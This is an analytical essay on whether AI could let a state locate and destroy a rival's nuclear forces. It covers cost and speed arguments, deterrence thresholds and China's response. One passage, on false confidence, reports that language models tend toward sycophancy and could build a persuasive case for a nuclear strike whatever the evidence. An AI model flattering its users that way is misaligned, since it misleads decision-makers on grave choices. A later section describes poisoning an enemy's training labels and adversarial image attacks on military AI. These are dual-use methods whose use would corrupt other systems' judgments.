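There is less evidence about machines escalating a conflict faster than people can follow. CSIS reports that Ukraine's drones found and struck aircraft on their own, using AI trained to recognise the aircraft. But it also calls them first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by video, so it is unclear how much the software did. Either way, people had spent a year and a half preparing the attack. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning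 in the 2026 war with Iran.

India and Pakistan escalated over four days through their leaders' choices. BASIC lists shorter decision times among the pressures on those leaders, but one delay in ending the fighting was a failed phone call. Pakistan's head of military operations couldn't reach his Indian counterpart on the morning of 10 May, reportedly because the Indian officer was in a meeting. A clash between two largely autonomous forces could go very differently, and neither side could rehearse it properly because each would keep its software secret.

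## Whether AI-driven weapons research could outpace the defender

Most of the sensors, interceptors and drones described so far already exist or extend existing designs, and they fall well short of what a disarming strike would need. The strongest recent version of the worry is that a state with a large lead in AI could overcome this shortfall by inventing and building much better weapons faster than a rival could adapt to them.

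*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerated, and that the resulting military advantage would overcome even nuclear deterrents.

### Pimpale's argument about cost

In 2026, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made the most detailed case in an AI Frontiers article and a longer post on his blog, pimpale. He thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. His argument has four steps.

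1. Most of the cost of aerospace hardware pays for cognitive work, such as design, analysis and paperwork.
2. By the mid-2030s, AI will be able to do most of that work.
3. A state with much better AI will then pay far less than its rival for similar hardware, which reverses the cost-exchange ratio.
4. That state can afford several huge projects at once: satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, more accurate missiles, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

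The projects support one another because better tracking leaves fewer missiles to intercept, and better interceptors reduce the need to find every launcher.

For the first step, Pimpale uses the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on building and launching rockets, which also involves some office work. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. The price is so much higher because manufacturers sell too few to spread out the cost of design and testing.

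He illustrates the third step with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, a state that relies on missile defence has to spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, that state spends only 10 cents for every $1 its rival spends. The rival can no longer protect its deterrent just by building more missiles.

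This example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale's main forecast is that military hardware will become ten times cheaper. It also assumes one interceptor per missile, although a defender would probably fire several at every object that might be a warhead. The last column below assumes four interceptors per object and one warhead and nine convincing decoys per missile.

| Price of an interceptor | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile with one interceptor | Cost if the missile carries nine decoys |
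|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $400 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $40 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $4 million |

In the simplest case, a tenfold fall in price would only let the defence break even. Even after a hundredfold fall, good, cheap decoys would leave the missile with a four-to-one advantage. Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoys, but the defender would need far more of them.

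### The costs that AI wouldn't remove

If AI makes only part of a job cheaper or faster, the rest of the job limits the improvement. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Pimpale acknowledges that it applies to weapons research. The overall improvement is

improvement = 1 / ((1 - a) + a/s)

where a is the share of the cost or time that AI reduces, and s is the factor by which AI reduces it.

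If AI eliminated all research, administration and sales costs at the two rocket companies, their total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of building and launching rockets to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. That is conceivable, because suppliers could cut their prices and larger production runs would help. But a hundredfold reduction would leave only 1 per cent of the original cost to pay for metal, propellant and technicians' wages.

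Pimpale expects AI to help cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labour that AI would hardly affect. The total would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction, unless engineers found a cheaper way to house the interceptors, such as grouping them in batteries, as he suggests.

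His estimate for interceptors in orbit is much more optimistic. He thinks 100,000 of them, each weighing about a tonne, might cost $20 billion, split evenly between hardware and launch. That assumes a launch price of $100 per kilogram. At $1,600 per kilogram, his figure for SpaceX's current Falcon 9, launch alone would cost $160 billion. Most of the saving on launch would therefore come from reusable rockets, which don't depend on an AI lead.

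Even $160 billion is only about a fifth of annual American defence spending, so the plan could be affordable if the interceptors were as cheap as Pimpale expects, but they might cost far more. The Congressional Budget Office's figures for Golden Dome's space layer work out at roughly $23 million per interceptor over 20 years, compared with Pimpale's estimate of $200,000, including launch. By his rule of thumb, 100,000 interceptors could stop ten missiles fired from one place, but an American missile submarine can carry 20, so he would rely on ground-based interceptors to stop the rest.

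Launch capacity and manufacturing skill are constraints as well as money. Putting the constellation in orbit would take 1,000 launches of a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes, or at least 200 a year to finish within the three to five years Pimpale allows for building a missile defence. Factories would also have to produce the interceptors to a consistent standard, which depends on skills that workers learn on the job and rarely write down. He calls this one of the largest uncertainties in his argument.

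### A century of sensing research in ten years

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, consider the same worry in terms of time instead of money. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. Navies would then have the sensors they had expected in 2080 by 2035, and those they had expected in 2130 by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, and in 2040 the last would not yet have made its first deployment. Sensors would already be fifty years ahead of those the submarine's designers expected it to face at the end of its service life, around 2080.

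All four authors worked for OpenAI, which sells AI and benefits when governments believe it will transform national power. They offer the scenario as an illustration, though, and do not predict whether or when it will happen. They also report that there are few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

The contrast with shipbuilding holds even if those numbers are inexact. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A state can't replace its submarines every time a rival improves its sensors, and it may not be able to modify the existing ones enough to keep them hidden.

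The weaker part of the scenario is the assumption that a century of progress would make submarines detectable. Making a magnetic sensor 1,000 times more sensitive increases its range only tenfold, and wake-detecting radar and lidar also have physical limits. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea, but they acknowledge that nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. Better superconductors might make sensors cheaper and more numerous, but they wouldn't remove the background magnetism that already hides submarines from the best sensors.

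Amdahl's law also applies to the tenfold speed-up. Suppose a new sonar takes ten years to develop, six for design and analysis and four for building prototypes and testing them at sea. If AI did the design and analysis a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over four years, so it would be about 2.5 times faster overall. A project could advance ten times faster only if the work that AI can't accelerate took up no more than a tenth of the original time.

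### What AI can already do for research

Pimpale points out in AI Frontiers that OpenAI's models have already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has solved protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

Engineers also use AI widely to write software, so Pimpale's forecast that AI will automate a significant share of software work by the mid-2030s looks too cautious. AI companies are now working on designing physical objects. Anthropic is training its models on electrical engineering, and it demonstrated their 3D modelling when it released Claude Fable 5.

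Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science as a whole. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science if its better predictions kept researchers using flawed theories for longer. Even Pimpale accepts that an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up weapons research, because people couldn't run experiments fast enough to supply it with results.

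Pimpale expects AI's engineering skills to catch up with its programming skills because models have tended to improve in many fields at once. That is plausible for design work, but testing is slower. An engineer who wants to know how a sonar performs in winter has to wait for winter or trust a simulation checked at sea. AI's achievements so far are strong evidence that it can do difficult cognitive work. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly a navy could field a new sensor, because work such as mathematical proof needs no sea trials.

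The armed forces also have to learn to use what their engineers build. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Winter-Levy similarly told 80,000 Hours that even if a breakthrough came overnight, testing it and updating military doctrine would take much longer.

### Whether the defender could keep up

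Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what would happen if one country developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Aschenbrenner imagines such a country using new sensors to find its rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure this would work, noting that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards, that missiles can run on 1950s technology, and that the weapons are not connected to a network an attacker could hack.

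This is a good reason to doubt that a cyber attack could disable the weapons themselves, though Goldstein and Salib accept that the systems carrying launch orders might be vulnerable. It is less reason to doubt that sensors could locate the weapons, since a simple missile is no harder to find than a complicated one. They also note that an AGI lead could be very valuable without disarming anyone, because the leading state might win wars in third countries, where its rivals' threats of nuclear retaliation would not be credible.

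The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mostly buy time, and that this time helps only states with their own AI industry. China could use it to design better ways of hiding and delivering its weapons. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent would gradually become obsolete. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overpower.

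The argument is convincing about China, but it probably underrates Russia's options. The best downloadable AI models are only some months behind the leading ones in late 2026, though Russia would still need enough chips to run them. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on models several years behind. The essay also treats economic decline as a step towards losing the deterrent, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea have little ability to force North Korea to do anything it strongly opposes, even though their combined economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

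Many countermeasures don't need AI. For example, Li's metal covers for mobile launchers would force the searcher to spend about 215 times as much on extra satellites as the covers cost. If AI made the satellites ten times cheaper and left the cost of the covers unchanged, the ratio would still be about 21 to 1. If it made them 100 times cheaper, the ratio would be about 2 to 1.

A large enough AI lead could still overcome this advantage if the leading state learned to see through each new disguise quickly. If it took six months to defeat a new type of decoy, and the other state then took a year to replace it, the launchers would be exposed two-thirds of the time. But some ways of hiding, such as choosing shelters at random, have no flaw for AI to discover.

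### When a window of vulnerability would open

A window of vulnerability is a period in which one state could disarm another because it has a new capability that the other cannot yet counter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a hypothetical Cold War example. If the United States had acquired fully developed ICBMs in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces.

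Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage, compared with how fast the threatened state adapts. As a simple formula, counting from the day the leading state starts building,

length of window = time before the rival notices + time the rival needs to respond - time the leader needs to build

If the answer is zero or less, there is no window. The figures below are illustrative, but the four years for large projects is the middle of Pimpale's range for missile defence, and the 11 years for a new submarine is the construction time of the first Columbia-class submarine.

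| New capability | Rival's answer | Time to build | Time before rival notices | Time to respond | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | Better decoys | 4 years | 6 months | 2 years | None |
| Drones that follow submarines | A quieter class of submarine | 4 years | 6 months | 11 years | 7.5 years |
| Software that finds launchers in existing satellite data, kept secret | New routes and decoys | 6 months | 3 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |
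| The same software, noticed at once | New routes and decoys | 6 months | None | 1 year | 6 months |

The rival's choice of countermeasure can matter more than the leader's speed. If the rival could confuse the drones with noise-makers that took a year to deploy, it wouldn't have to wait 11 years for quieter submarines. It can also shorten its response time by preparing decoys and alternative routes before it knows of a specific threat.

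Whether an attacker could outpace the defender also depends on secrecy. A state could hardly hide thousands of new satellites or a huge fleet of drones, but Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not notice a sudden improvement in how well the state analyses data it already collects. Better software is therefore the most likely source of a temporary advantage that the rival doesn't notice. It is also the most limited kind of advance, because it can't reveal a submarine or launcher that left no trace in the data.

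A temporary advantage against one type of weapon would rarely be enough to disarm a nuclear state. To disarm Russia, an attacker would need to threaten its silos, mobile launchers and submarines at the same time. Britain is much more exposed to a single breakthrough because its secure force is usually one submarine.

The AI lead would also have to last. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If AI made all research ten times faster, seven months would produce nearly six years of progress at the old pace, which helps explain why Aschenbrenner thinks months could decide the outcome. But if China stayed seven months behind, then long before the United States finished a four-year construction project, China would have AI as capable as the United States had when it started, and could use it to design countermeasures. A window for a disarming strike that requires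 large amounts of new hardware is much more likely if the lead keeps growing. Pimpale thinks it might, because better AI can help its owner develop the next generation sooner.

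## How certain an attacker would have to be

A state with the sensors and weapons for a disarming strike would still have to decide to use them, or convince its rival that it would. That depends on how much risk of retaliation its leaders would accept, which scholars have debated for decades.

### How much survivability deters

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, thought that a vulnerable arsenal was still a strong deterrent, because few rational leaders would accept even a small chance of losing several cities. Robert Jervis, a deterrence theorist, thought that disputes between nuclear powers depended more on resolve than on who had more weapons. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calls people who share Waltz's view optimists. The pessimists, who include Press and his co-author Lieber, reply that deterrence also has to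 work against an unusually aggressive enemy, or a desperate one that is losing a war.

Ellsberg's comparison between striking and waiting suggests that each side is right about different circumstances. If we rearrange the rule to find the smallest chance of retaliation that makes waiting the better choice, we get

chance of retaliation needed = (V + qD') / (V + D)

where, as before, V is the gain from success, q is the chance that the rival attacks first, and D and D' are the damage from a failed strike and from the rival's attack. The table assumes that V is 5 and that both kinds of damage are 100.

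| Chance that the rival attacks first | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 52% |

In peacetime, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, much as Waltz believed. In a severe crisis, the same attacker might accept a risk ten times as high. The chance of retaliation needed to deter also rises if a failed strike would still benefit the attacker. If it would halve the damage from retaliation, the 24 per cent in the third row becomes 45 per cent.

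Press's best evidence is that nearly all nuclear states have rejected the optimistic view for their own forces and tried to make retaliation certain. Long and Green's account of the American hunt for Soviet submarines and mobile missiles also shows a state working hard to improve its odds long after both sides could destroy each other.

But this evidence is about what makes a state feel safe, and much less may be enough to deter an attacker. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, while reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. He was talking about whether the United States would be willing to retaliate for its allies, but the same gap can exist when the doubt is about whether its weapons would survive.

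### China's reliance on an attacker's doubt

For decades China kept a small arsenal that a superpower might have been able to destroy. Wu Riqiang (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, argues that China relied on "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker couldn't be confident of destroying every weapon. Wu thinks Lieber and Press were wrong in 2006 to assume that the United States had perfect intelligence. He also thinks some optimists are too confident in this uncertainty, because it could be too small to deter anyone.

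To find out how much was enough, Wu looked for the point when foreign governments began to believe that China could retaliate. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, said the United States had some ability to disarm China but none to disarm the Soviet Union. By 1974, American intelligence analysts credited China with a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. The main change was that China had deployed a mobile missile, the DF-3. China had only about 25, and each took four hours to prepare and needed a convoy of service trucks.

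China's own leaders were not confident in their missile force until about 1984. In the mid-1970s, very few of their missile regiments could launch without outside technicians. Until about 1980, units also spent half of each year unable to operate their missiles, because experienced soldiers had left and new recruits were still in training. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed the missiles but not whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could.

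In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) later modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in any of them, and Wu concludes that China needed very little to feel that it had an effective deterrent.

This history is good evidence that rivals rate a weak force more highly than its owner does, but weaker evidence that the force prevented an attack. The United States didn't attack China in 1971 either, when Kissinger thought the United States could destroy some of China's weapons, so something other than China's force may have been holding it back.

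China also seems less willing than it was to rely on an attacker's doubt. According to the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of a seminar by Wu, China used to put political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability, but American progress in counterforce and missile defence probably leaves it little choice but to improve its forces. American interceptors make China unsure whether its surviving missiles would get through, and Wu found no historical case showing how much uncertainty is enough to deter an attacker with missile defences.

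How certain an attacker would have to be also depends on how much damage it would accept. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The US government, however, has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that would accept the loss of two cities doesn't have to be certain of destroying every weapon. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who examine whether the United States should keep trying to limit damage from China, report that Chinese experts were alarmed when American officials wouldn't say whether they accepted mutual vulnerability.

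### What a president would have to believe

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, largely because an attacker would need to be so certain of success. It would have to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines simultaneously, using a plan with thousands of steps that nobody had ever carried out.

Engineers normally gain confidence in a system by testing it. They need about 300 trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time. An attacker can't run even one full trial of a disarming strike.

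An attacker can test some parts of a disarming strike, though. The United States could spend years testing a system that tracks Chinese launchers, checking its results against later photographs or reports from spies. If the system were right every time, American leaders would have good reason to trust it in peacetime. But they still wouldn't know how Chinese crews would behave after an alert, or which countermeasures China was saving for a war.

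Lalwani argues that a state cannot be certain where all its rival's weapons are unless it is certain that it has seen through every countermeasure. A system could correctly locate 135 launchers and miss a 136th that the attacker didn't know existed. Until New START expired, the United States and Russia reduced this problem by declaring their deployed forces to each other.

A president would probably ask how the system had reached its conclusion. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that even the engineers who build generative AI models struggle to work out how a model reached a particular answer. The system could generate an explanation, but the president's advisers might have no way to tell whether it was accurate.

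Even a president who believed the system might refuse to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy notes that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it was the only nuclear power, partly because its leaders didn't want another war and thought the public wouldn't tolerate an attack. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and couldn't have been sure of a quick victory. A state that could disarm its rival in an hour would be more tempted to attack.

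A state losing an AI race might also be tempted to strike before its rival won. Winter-Levy thinks the risk of retaliation would weigh more heavily on its leaders, because they know what a nuclear war would look like and can only guess at what would happen if a rival had much better AI. That is plausible, though leaders who expected to lose their country either way might give retaliation less weight.

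### How AI could help the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may make it harder for an attacker to know what is happening. Military leaders have often predicted the opposite. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that the military would be able to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface within the first quarter of the 21st century. That period has ended, and American officials still disagree about how many launchers Iran has left.

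Geist gives two reasons why more data won't solve the problem. One is that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. To decide which data to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the enemy is trying to deceive it. The attacker can't simply get that theory from the data, because the enemy may have corrupted the data needed to check it.

His other reason comes from computer science. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks twice, an hour apart. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the first picture with those in the second. A good algorithm can find the best match quickly without trying them all. But with three or more pictures, no known method is fast in every case, and the work can grow much faster than the amount of data.

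Lin points out two limits to this argument. It applies to the hardest possible cases, which might never arise in practice, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. Both are good points about ordinary battles, where a commander who finds most of the enemy's tanks will probably win. They are less reassuring for someone planning a disarming strike, because an answer that is 98 per cent right could leave several missiles unaccounted for, and the enemy can deliberately make the problem as hard as possible. Still, false data looks like the more serious obstacle, because faster computers won't correct it.

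AI can help produce that false data. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that would work out how best to mislead an enemy. A state could build decoys and also insert fake transmissions into its real radio traffic, leaving an enemy fewer clean examples to learn from. Generative adversarial networks suit this work because one neural network produces fakes while another is trained to spot them, and the fakes improve until the second network can no longer tell them from the real thing.

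A state can also corrupt the data that an enemy uses to train its AI. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, suggests hacking into the enemy's training images and changing the labels, so that a program learns to identify a launcher as a lorry. A missile unit could also mislead the enemy's software without hacking, by following the same routine in every peacetime exercise and abandoning it in a war, so that the software would search in the wrong places.

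Another method is to fool a program after it has been trained. Researchers have made programs classify images as whatever they chose by changing the images too slightly for people to notice. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, note that this can work even without access to the program. In those tests, however, the researchers controlled every pixel, while a missile crew can control only what is on and around its launcher. A pattern that fools a camera from one angle may also not fool it from another, and it may not fool a radar at all.

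According to Lin, the side that hides has an advantage because it knows its own forces better. China can test a new cover on a real launcher, using its own satellites and AI, while the United States has to guess what the cover looks like. But China can't test the cover against the American software, so it may keep trusting a disguise for years after American analysts have learned to recognise it.

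Press makes the more general reply that finders learn too. Early programs were easy to fool, but machine learning is good at picking out faint patterns, and it improves with more data and computing power. Analysts can also check a suspicious result against other sources, as Kallenborn notes. A particular trick may therefore not work for long, but the attacker still can't be certain, because it has to see through every trick in use on the day of the strike. Geist's argument thus gives attackers more reason to hesitate than it gives defenders to relax. Press says that even sceptics about AI accept that states will be less confident that their forces can survive.

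### The danger of false confidence

All of this assumes that leaders will notice how uncertain they should be, and they may not. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, even when there are signs that it is wrong. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment. In an episode of the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Horowitz discussed both problems and noted that nuclear uses of AI have to rely on simulated data. An AI system could therefore do very well in every simulation without anyone knowing whether the simulations resembled a real war.

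Geist and Lohn worry that people who rely on AI for everyday tasks, such as choosing a route to drive, will trust it too much in a nuclear crisis. Some of the experts they consulted thought no leader would let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war. Others could imagine becoming comfortable with the idea, and younger people seemed more willing.

Leaders can also get bad advice because their advisers know what they want to hear. In 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded the following year and found no stockpiles. AI advisers could have the same fault, because language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A president who asked a model to show that a strike would work might get a persuasive case for it, whatever the evidence.

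Repeated assessments make this worse. Suppose a strike has a 70 per cent chance of success, but one assessment in 20 wrongly puts it above 95 per cent. If a government orders a new assessment every month and the errors are independent, it has a 71 per cent chance of receiving at least one of these mistaken assessments within two years. Leaders looking for a reason to attack could act on that assessment and ignore the others.

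Agreement between sensors can also be misleading. If a decoy has a one in ten chance of fooling each of three independent sensors, it will fool all three only once in a thousand attempts. But if the same AI model interprets the data from all three, and the decoy has a one in ten chance of exploiting a flaw in that model, it could fool all three once in ten attempts, and the president would see the same agreement in either case.

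The person who makes the final decision may have only the machine's output to base it on. The Arms Control Association calls the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, partly because nuclear states haven't agreed on what it means.

### When a rival believes the capability exists

Geist and Lohn's 2018 RAND study was one of the first to look closely at the effect of beliefs about AI. In May and June 2017, they held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. At the first, 16 people discussed scenarios such as a Russian lead in nuclear weapons or a successful Pakistani use of tactical ones. The second had 19 participants, including AI researchers and nuclear weapons experts. At the third, 15 people, many of them from the US government, considered how they would respond to the problems raised at the first two.

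Participants in the second workshop disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear experts, thought it could. Another, which included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, thought states would be able to fool the AI. When participants in the third workshop discussed the problem, they suggested attacking the enemy's sensors and communications instead of its AI.

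Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to make much difference. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it barely worked. "Subversionists" concentrated on how an enemy might trick the AI. A state that trusted its ability to fool a tracking system would feel safer, but one that thought it could fool an enemy's warning system might be tempted to attack.

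They also used a RAND model of attacks on mobile launchers. Even if an attacker knew exactly where a launcher was when firing at it, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying it after a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close range could destroy it. An attacker would therefore want to move weapons near its rival's borders, where the rival would probably see them and might fire its missiles before it lost them.

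Their main conclusion was that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. The table shows why beliefs matter so much.

| | Victim thinks the strike would work | Victim thinks the strike would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker thinks it would work** | The victim may give in, or fire first | The attacker makes threats, the victim ignores them, and the attacker may strike |
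| **Attacker thinks it would fail** | The victim prepares for an attack that nobody is planning | Deterrence holds |

Beliefs about whether a disarming strike would work affect whether a war starts, while the strike's actual effectiveness affects how the war ends. The capability is also easier to use as a threat than in an attack, because an attacker has to trust its own system, while a state that wants concessions may only need its rival to be unsure whether the strike would work. Geist and Lohn think a more powerful state could win a dispute this way without making an explicit threat.

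The workshops are evidence of what informed people thought in 2017, before large language models. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so the study may underrepresent the complacent view. But their point about beliefs doesn't depend on how good AI was then. Beliefs are also central to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which argues that the risks states take with nuclear uses of AI depend on how their beliefs about AI's progress compare with its actual progress.

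Kallenborn thinks that AI might make a successful strike possible only briefly, and that in a crisis neither side would know whether one was possible. The workshop participants expected the risk to be highest just after AI created a new capability, when nobody yet knew how often it would fail.

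## How threatened states protect their ability to retaliate

A state that suspects its weapons can be found will probably act before it has proof. It can make its forces larger, harder to find or quicker to fire, or arrange for retaliation to go ahead without an order from the capital. China is taking several of these measures at once. All of them have drawbacks, and some make an accidental war more likely.

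### More warheads and silos

China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 by the end of that year would take growth of about 76 warheads a year, compared with an average of about 47 so far. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the department reported slower production in 2024 and has left an older projection of 1,500 by 2035 out of its last three annual reports.

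The most visible change is the 350 new missile silos that China has finished or is building. Of these, 320 are in three desert fields, spaced about 3 km apart and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 of them hold missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues examined commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading.

Silos protect a force by using up the attacker's warheads. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of the 320 silos, and each warhead has an 85 per cent chance of success, it uses 640 warheads and about seven silos survive. It has to attack the empty silos too, unless it knows which ones they are. If only 100 silos held missiles, the attacker would still use 640 warheads, and about two loaded silos would survive on average. If China's mobile ICBM launchers were moving at 40 km/h, covering them would take at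 least another 1,080 warheads. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on all its ballistic missiles.

A larger force also needs more nuclear material. China's existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but Kristensen and colleagues think that adding many more by 2035 would require new production. Zhang considers this a weaker constraint than people often assume. Quality may be a bigger problem. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't open properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs.

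### Why China is building

Zhang argues that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could hit Soviet cities, it stopped expanding its force and producing nuclear material. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat. They worried that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could defeat a small force, and they decided the scale of the new one during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. China maintains that nothing fundamental has changed. In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and said it keeps its forces at the minimum national security requires.

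Some American officials and analysts think China wants parity with the United States, leverage over its neighbours or the ability to fight a limited nuclear war. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study also questions whether China still seeks only a stable nuclear balance, given its growing interest in launching under attack and its stated goal of building a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system".

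China's fear that its nuclear forces wouldn't survive a first strike explains its silos and warning satellites well. The size of the buildup is hard to explain as a bid for parity with the United States, because even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. But the Pentagon thinks China is also probably pursuing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons for accurate regional missiles, which fear of a first strike doesn't explain as well. These weapons would add little to China's ability to retaliate against American cities and would be better suited to a limited war. Kristensen and colleagues expect that several motives combined, including prestige. Motives can also change once the weapons exist, and a state that built its force out of fear can later use it to support threats.

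If Zhang is right, the size of China's build-up will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States chooses to build. His explanation would look much weaker if China kept expanding at the same pace after the United States had accepted limits on both.

### Dispersal, decoys and submarines

China has doubled the number of launchers in some mobile missile brigades from six to 12 and introduced a launcher that performs better off-road. It also trains missile crews to do one another's jobs, so that a driver can launch the missile if the specialists are dead. Decoys and tunnels are cheap compared with the satellites needed to defeat them.

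The greater drawback of dispersal is political. China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, and a launcher that leaves its garrison without a warhead can't retaliate. To disperse a force that can, leaders have to hand warheads to the armed forces early in a crisis, and the road and rail convoys carrying them would make good targets. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that President Xi Jinping would hand over warheads in normal times, since he has recently purged the leadership of the missile force.

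Submarines have the same problem, because a submarine on patrol cannot retaliate unless it is carrying its warheads. Some American officials say China's submarines carry warheads on patrol, but this is unconfirmed. China is fitting its six ballistic-missile submarines with longer-range missiles so that they can stay in defended waters, and it is building more submarines, including a new class. The two newest of the six appear to have better sound-proofing. Guarding the fleet takes ships and aircraft that China would also want for a conventional war.

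A state can also put interceptors around its missiles. This is much easier than defending cities, because the defence can succeed even if many warheads get through. If China could stop half the warheads in the attack on its 320 silos, about 106 silos would survive instead of seven. But a rival might suspect that the same interceptors could protect cities from the rival's own retaliation.

### Launch on warning

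A state that launches on warning doesn't need its silos to survive, because the missiles have left before the attack arrives. China calls this an "early warning counterstrike". By early 2025 it probably had five early-warning satellites, and its missile force practises responding to warnings. In a November 2021 exercise, instructors told a battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander skipped the usual evacuation and ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear whether the battalion had nuclear missiles.

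Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its changing doctrine than its number of warheads. This makes sense, because a state that planned only to absorb an attack would have less use for fast warning. But warning satellites also help a state disperse its forces in time, and could later support a missile defence. Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that China has abandoned its promise not to strike first. China also couldn't launch most of its force on warning while most of its warheads stay in storage.

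The United States can launch on warning too, but Lieber and Press write that its planners don't rely on it. They build enough weapons, of different types, to retaliate after absorbing an attack. This is expensive, but it gives a president time to wait before deciding whether to launch. A state that can't afford as many weapons has to decide faster, before an attack destroys the ones it has.

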